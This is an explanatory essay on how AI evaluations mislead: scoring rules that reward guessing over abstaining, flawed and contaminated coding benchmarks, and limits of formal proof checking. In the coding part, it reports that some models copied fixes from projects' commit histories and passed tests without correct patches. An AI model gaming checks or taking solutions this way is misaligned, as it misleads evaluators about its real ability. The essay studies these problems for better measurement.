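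Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, a test of software repair that gives zero for admitting failure, the same score as for a faulty patch. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, responses that do not help the user get 3 or 4, and fair ones with problems such as factual errors get 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

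The alternative is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. For this to be zero when p equals t, L must be t/(1 − t). Then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0 exactly when p > t

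With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2). A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Awarding t points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

### Rescoring two models on SimpleQA

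OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below give the published figures. The other rows give the scores calculated from those figures under each scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
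| Score by accuracy | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini leads by 2 percentage points on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of about 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to reverse the ranking, so the choice of threshold hardly matters for this comparison. Both models score below zero under either penalty, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

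Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and also tried telling the models never to decline. With that instruction, the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, went from 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong to 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. o4-mini hardly changed, from 20.6% right to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini now had the higher accuracy, so the original ranking had reflected how willing each model was to guess.

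Judging by the same figures, GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. With the instruction, it answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. So about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

### Open-rubric evaluations

An open-rubric evaluation states the scoring rule in the prompt so the model can adjust to it. For example, the prompt may say that declining earns 75% of the points for a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether such evaluations would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They tested four leading models of early 2026 on SimpleQA, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the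 first answer; otherwise it declines.

Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
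| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score. Scores without a penalty rose under a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining, because declining is pointless there. The check also helped when the researchers applied the penalty without stating it, so penalising errors is enough to make the check worthwhile.

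Even without the check, stating the rule raised scores by 3 to 20 points per 100 questions when the penalty was 1. But when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the prompt stated the rule.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers in late 2026

Kalai and colleagues complained that the main leaderboards rarely include tests of hallucination. That has begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in the company's main index, including AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall that labels declined answers separately.

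AA-Omniscience also has a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. Calculated from the SimpleQA figures above, the rate is 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. The June blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quotes rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly.

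A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give many wrong answers. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong and 1 declined has a rate of 90%, while one with 40 right, 20 wrong and 40 declined has a rate of 33% but more than twice as many errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's two published figures together put a limit on its wrong answers. If it answers at least 45% of questions correctly, it answers at most 55% × 4.2%, or 2.3%, wrongly. Its score would be well above zero even if 9 points were deducted for each wrong answer.

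Benchmarks can also score the confidence a model reports. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced such a score in November for its Decision Index, which compares models that choose among given options. Each answer earns between 0 and 100 points, above 50 if it is right and below 50 if it is wrong. The model's confidence moves the score within each half, so a tentative wrong answer scores higher than a confident one. The three leading models scored 73, 73 and 72. Two of the tests in the index also phrase the option to decline in ten different ways, which makes it harder for a model to do well by learning one phrase.

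Calibration alone would be a poor substitute for these scores. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

### How much do scoring rules explain?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises accuracy, but they do not measure how strongly accuracy influences developers. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a lower score does not always prevent a release. The range of hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience suggests that developers have considerable freedom over how often their models decline to answer.

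Training on human ratings can also encourage models to guess, because raters tend to dislike refusals, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four families of small open models. When the models were trained on preferences between responses, their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points on average, while their accuracy barely changed.

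However, the incentive to guess may be stronger than a study of leaderboards suggests, because verifiable rewards that give no credit for declining to answer also encourage guessing during training. Search tools do not remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining when the search finds nothing. Accuracy scoring is therefore probably one cause of confident errors, but no experiment here shows how much it contributes.

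### Who sets the threshold?

The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong load limit for a lift. They accept that benchmark designers cannot know this harm, but argue that even an arbitrary confidence threshold for answering allows fair grading if the prompt states it. One model can then be best at every threshold, since it can answer more or fewer questions as instructed. If the threshold is hidden, other models may outscore a model tuned for one penalty when a different penalty applies.

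Based on the scores in the table, when the prompt did not state the rule, the consistency check was worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro only if the threshold was above about 34%, and for GPT-5 only if it was above about 19%. A developer who wanted an answer whenever the model had at least a one in four chance of being right would have kept the check for GPT-5 and rejected it for Gemini.

High thresholds also require very accurate reference answers. If 15% of the references are wrong and an answer marked wrong loses 9 points, a model that is always correct would average 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points per question, so it would score higher by declining every question.

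Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that users rarely state a threshold. A model that follows stated thresholds well could still misjudge how cautious to be when someone asks about a medicine without stating one. Tests without a stated threshold are still needed to detect this, and their designers have to decide how much each kind of error matters.

### Can models follow a stated threshold?

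The four models in the *Nature* experiment generally declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but their negative scores at 75% and 90% show that they still answered too many. The prompt's wording can matter as much as the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100% with 13 of them.

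Moon tested this more closely on 12 versions of small open models, using the same rule as Kalai and colleagues. With a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that rate to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold. A high rate of declining therefore doesn't prove that a model is following the rule.

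The models might have ignored the threshold because they could not estimate their chance of being right. Moon tested this by giving them the estimate. For example, a model told that a proposed answer had a 70% chance of being correct should give it at a threshold of 50% and decline at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when these two had to judge their own answers, they declined only about 3 percentage points more often at a threshold of 90% than at 50%.

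Training partly helped. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Another version, trained on four thresholds, correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when also asked to reply in a few words, it answered 93% of questions.

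A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and released only the answers above the threshold. At 50%, this method answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7%. The adjustment did not always work on other questions. After it was made using one set of trivia questions, the program answered 29% of a different set at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if it had answered none.

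## Does passing the tests show that a program is correct?

Comparing a program with a recorded solution works badly because two correct programs can look completely different. Benchmark designers therefore run the program and check what it does. Passing the tests makes it plausible that the program is correct, but it could still fail on inputs nobody tried, or the tests' expected results could be wrong.

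### How SWE-bench decides

SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and many later benchmarks of software repair copy its design. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. It starts from an issue, in which a user reports a fault or asks for a change, and from the pull request that resolved it, which is a set of changes that the project accepted. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests that decide the result:

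- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything else.

The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

One task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations such as x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17), where the two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, x = 0 is a solution, but the function did not return it. A fail-to-pass test could call the function with these numbers and check whether the results include 0. A patch that made the function always return 0 would pass that test but fail a regression test for the square roots of 4 modulo 7, which are 2 and 5. A patch that returned 0 only for the exact numbers in the first test would pass both tests and still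 be wrong.

The verdict also depends on the machines that run the tests and on whether the results are read correctly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group leaves out 16 of 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called UTBoost, in which repairing the program that reads the test logs was enough to change the outcome for 79 patches.

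### Why tests err in both directions

Suppose a fault affects 1% of all possible inputs. Ten tests with random inputs will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 764 random inputs, the probability falls to about 0.05%, but a fault that affects one input in a million would still go undetected more than 99.9% of the time. Developers choose their test inputs deliberately, so they catch the faults they thought of more often than random inputs would. A test can also run a faulty line of code without checking the line's result.

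Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring an exact error message that isn't in the task description. Adding more tests doesn't fix this. Because a patch has to pass every test, an extra test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. For a fixed set of patches, adding tests can therefore lower the false positive rate, but it can only raise the false negative rate or leave it unchanged.

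*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of how many errors weak tests can miss. Its tool, EvalPlus, extended HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each problem, and a program varied them, for example by adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list. A reference solution supplied the expected results. With the added tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the extended set.

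One of the problems asks for the numbers that two lists have in common, in ascending order. ChatGPT's program sorted these numbers but then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed the original tests because results such as 2, 3, 4 came out in order anyway, but it failed a new test whose correct answer was 1, 6, 8.

The new tests depend on the reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of those (11%). One of the 18, a function for checking dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing bracket, and none of the original tests had exposed the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

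### How many passing patches are wrong?

HumanEval's problems are short and the models in that study are old, but the same weakness affects larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers screened and OpenAI published in 2024. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tasks' tests, written by the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They then used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code connected to the changed lines, including parts that no test had reached. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and new tests to reject them.

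The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. These scores give a rough false positive rate for the original tests. If the stronger tests judged every patch correctly and the original tests rejected no correct patch, the agent got 37.8% of the tasks wrong. The original tests would then have accepted incorrect patches on 16.6% of the tasks, which is about 44% of the agent's incorrect patches.

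Some of the rejections are debatable. One task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text at that point, and the original test used only a text password. The stronger test also used passwords stored as numbers, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert them to text. Those patches are incorrect only if Django has to accept numeric passwords, and it is not obvious from the request whether it does.

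Yu and colleagues also found that their new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, because the tests required details of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. They call this a false negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that the figure is the share of tasks with overly strict tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

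PatchDiff, a study that Wu and colleagues also review, left more of its verdicts uncertain. Of 877 passing patches from three systems, 68 failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' available tests. Generated tests flagged 260 patches for suspicious differences from the developers' fix. The researchers inspected 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain, so the share of inspected patches that were wrong could be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

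That uncertainty also applies to a more recent result for Claude Opus 4.8. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a project that attaches machine-checked proofs to software tasks, used an AI auditor to look for tests that the developers' fix passed and the model's patch failed. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Nearly a third of the patches that had passed were therefore no longer counted as correct, though some of them may be valid alternatives to the developers' fix.

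A pass is weaker evidence if the agent has already used the test to improve its patch. In another experiment from the same review, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that a program had generated for the task, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. The model then revised its patches using the results of the generated tests. After the revisions, 251 patches passed the generated tests, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests.

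### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI instead examined tasks that a model often failed. In 2024, three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove unfair ones, which left the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI reviewed the 138 of those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws in their tests or descriptions.

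In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they enforced details of one particular solution. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had complained that its diagram generator ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams.

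In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. In the `nthroot_mod` task, for example, the description covers only one of the three issues that the developers' pull request resolved, so models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Even so, 16% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

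OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0% in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, so it must have passed at least seven of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required from how the rest of the project was written, or its training data may have included the solutions.

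### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To pass the tests for one of them, a solution needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

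The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns per task to try different approaches. Each model reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini received only the identifier of a task about checking usernames and produced both the description and the fix. OpenAI published the strongest cases after reviewing them by hand. These cases are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they do not show how much this raised the models' scores.

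If a model remembers the developers' fix and writes it out, the resulting program is as correct as the original, but this contamination makes the success poor evidence that the model could repair code it has never seen. Contamination and weak tests also need different remedies, as Wu and colleagues note, because either problem can occur without the other, as when a brand-new task has weak tests.

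Contamination makes narrow tests more misleading. A model that wasn't trained on the Pylint fix will probably fail because it won't use the function name the tests require, while a model that has memorized the name can pass. On tasks like this, a higher score may reflect only more exposure to the answers.

### The replacement had similar flaws

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the center also adopted the benchmark for a public dashboard. Within eight months, leading models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

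Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This procedure found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

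The audit *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* covered the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This criterion is narrower because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

Models passed many of the tasks that OpenAI judged broken. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks remain after removing those the agents judged broken, and 482 after removing those the engineers did. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. Tests that check too little account for some of these passes, but the agents put only 30 tasks in that category and the engineers 69. The remaining passes, at least 26 by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers', were on tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions.

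The models may have inferred the missing requirements or remembered the developers' code, and some may have copied it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

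### Which flaws raise scores and which lower them?

| Flaw | What happens | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict (narrow) tests | Tests require a name, message or design that the task does not mention | Lowers |
| Incomplete instructions (wide tests) | Tests check behaviour that the task leaves out | Lowers |
| Misleading instructions | The description points towards behaviour that the tests reject | Lowers |
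| Unreliable environment | A correct patch fails because of, say, the wrong Python version | Lowers |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete or faulty patch passes | Raises |
| Contamination | The model remembers the fix from training | Raises |
| Access to the solution | The agent finds the fix while working on the task | Raises |
| Misread test logs | The benchmark records the wrong result | Either |

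The flaws an audit finds depend on which cases it examines. OpenAI's first audit examined tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect solutions. Yu and colleagues examined patches that had passed, so they could not find correct patches that the original tests had rejected. The two results are compatible because a benchmark can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. These errors may partly cancel out in a total score, but the ranking can still be wrong if some models benefit more than others.

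### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Open-source projects use tests, but a maintainer responsible for the code also reads each pull request and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published a study of how often maintainers' decisions match the test results.

Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI models, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so their decisions often differed from the projects' earlier ones.

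METR used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Across five models, the pass rate on the tests averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The adjustment assumes that inconsistent reviewing lowers the acceptance rate by the same proportion for AI patches as for human ones.

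The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not resolve the issue or broke other code, which makes them incorrect in the narrow sense. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and these are incorrect only if the specification includes those conventions. The 24-point gap includes both kinds of rejection, so it overstates how many patches behaved wrongly.

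The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the issue. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

METR also tried a more lenient criterion that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from patches that the maintainers considered nearly ready.

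The main comparison assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the sample was small and not random, and the true share of such issues could be as high as about 19%. Also, a flawed test affects the results only when a model writes a correct patch that fails it.

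METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR found only weak evidence that it was growing over time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

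### Coding benchmarks at the end of 2026

Evaluators have since moved to standards that combine tests with other checks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives equal weight to three benchmarks, and neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro is among them:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 software engineering tasks.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.
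- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 technical questions, which are graded with rubrics.

An attempt that would otherwise pass scores zero if the agent broke the rules. On FrontierCode, a scanner and a model judge look for forbidden access to the solution.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the original version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must satisfy to pass, and lesser criteria that affect only its score. They also tested the criteria by trying to write a wrong solution that would pass and a valid one that would fail.

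One of the grading methods addresses the `get_annotation` problem by having a language model adapt the tests to the names and messages in the agent's patch. The benchmark then runs the adapted tests as usual. This should reduce false negatives, though a careless adaptation could let a faulty patch through. Another method runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail.

A patch can work and still fail FrontierCode. In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch violates a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. FrontierCode's pass rate therefore measures something closer to whether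 a maintainer would merge the patch, which is METR's question, than to correctness in the narrow sense.

Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, based on the company's own analysis. They use this figure for false positives in one place and for all misclassifications in another.

To avoid contamination, Cognition does not plan to publish its tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code that the company licensed from businesses. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one faulty task could shift a model's score by up to 10 percentage points. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro only because it could read their tests.

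## What does a mathematical proof settle, and what does it leave open?

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so it passes the first 40 tests. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Passing tests, however many, can't show that a formula like this always works. A proof covers every case at once by deriving the claim in steps that each follow from what came before. If every step is valid, the theorem is true. It is hard to be sure that every step is valid, and that the theorem is the one people wanted proved.

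### Grading a final answer and grading a proof

Many mathematics contests require only a number as the answer. On the AIME, an American contest for school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it without checking the argument. The USA Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs for six problems, and examiners award up to seven points for each.

Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts grade the proofs that 11 leading models wrote for the 2025 olympiad. Models of that generation did very well on the AIME, but most of the 11 earned less than 5% of the points on the olympiad, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter. The olympiad's problems are harder, which must explain part of the drop, so the drop does not measure only the effect of grading.

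Those scores are now out of date. Four months later, in July 2025, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to a Google DeepMind announcement cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that by late November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. *Proof or Bluff?* is still right to warn that a score on final answers does not measure the ability to write proofs.

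Expert grading also gets harder as the problems do. An olympiad examiner can compare answers with an official solution, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, acknowledges that correctness there is hard to establish without expert review. Such reviews are slow, and experts can miss errors. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. Aaronson welcomed it in a blog post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, then added that another mathematician had found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma and that Keller and Klein had retracted the paper.

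### How a proof checker works

A proof checker can only check a proof written in a formal language. Most of the proofs described here are written in Lean, and Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) lists several other languages, including Rocq and Isabelle. A person or a model first writes the definitions and the theorem in the formal language, and then the proof. Search programs and AI models can help find the steps by any method. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the finished proof against the fixed rules of a logic, so nobody has to trust whatever found the proof.

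Here is a well-known false proof that a kernel would reject:

1. Let a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Cancel a − b: a + b = b.

With a = b = 1, the last line is 2 = 1. A hurried reader may accept step 5 because cancelling a common factor is usually fine. Lean's cancellation rule requires a proof that the factor is not zero. Here the factor, a − b, is zero, so no such proof exists and the kernel rejects the step.

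Formal proof checking has a false positive rate very close to zero, provided that the formal statement is the right one. Scientific American, reporting OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can break down, describes certification in Lean as all but guaranteeing correctness. Lean's kernel could itself have a fault, but checking the proof again in a different system makes this much less of a worry. A proof file can also contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof that Lean accepts with a warning, or extra axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`, so a reader can check for both in seconds.

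A checker can still produce false negatives, because it cannot accept even a perfect proof until somebody has formalised it, or rewritten it in the formal language. That used to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that a computer scientist proposed formalising Wiles's proof about a decade after its publication, and that a community project to do so began in 2024. In 2026 the company's model Claude finished a formal proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. To know that the theorem holds, people need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not the whole proof.

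### Is the formal statement the one people meant?

A theorem can be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes, so there can be no exceptions. "No even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true for the same reason.

Nobody would be fooled by that one, but the contradiction can be harder to see. The following Lean theorem has Fermat's Last Theorem as its conclusion and a proof one line long:

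```
theorem fermat (h : ∀ k : ℕ, k - 1 < k) :
    ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 2 < n →
      a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd (h 0) (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

The first line makes the harmless-looking assumption that k − 1 is less than k for every natural number k. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, and for k = 0 the assumption becomes that 0 is less than 0. The last line uses the fact that no natural number is less than 0 to get a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

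The kernel is right to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from an assumption that never holds, because the proven theorem is only that Fermat's Last Theorem holds if the assumption does. The list of axioms also looks normal. A good precaution is to ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which nobody could supply here. Another is to replace the conclusion with something false and see whether the proof still works.

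A definition can be wrong even when the assumptions don't contradict each other. For example, a definition of "prime" that includes 1 would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it. Mathematicians can test a definition by proving simple facts about it, such as that 2 is prime and 1 is not.

Formal proofs can be released before anyone has checked that their formal statements match the original problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, describing 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42%, or about 156. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues call such corrections normal for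 research mathematics.

A certificate can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that Lean accepted one counterexample, while the six manuscripts also claim there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the claim of infinitely many needs its own proof, and a reader who sees only "verified in Lean" could easily miss the difference.

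### How mathematicians came to trust three results from 2026

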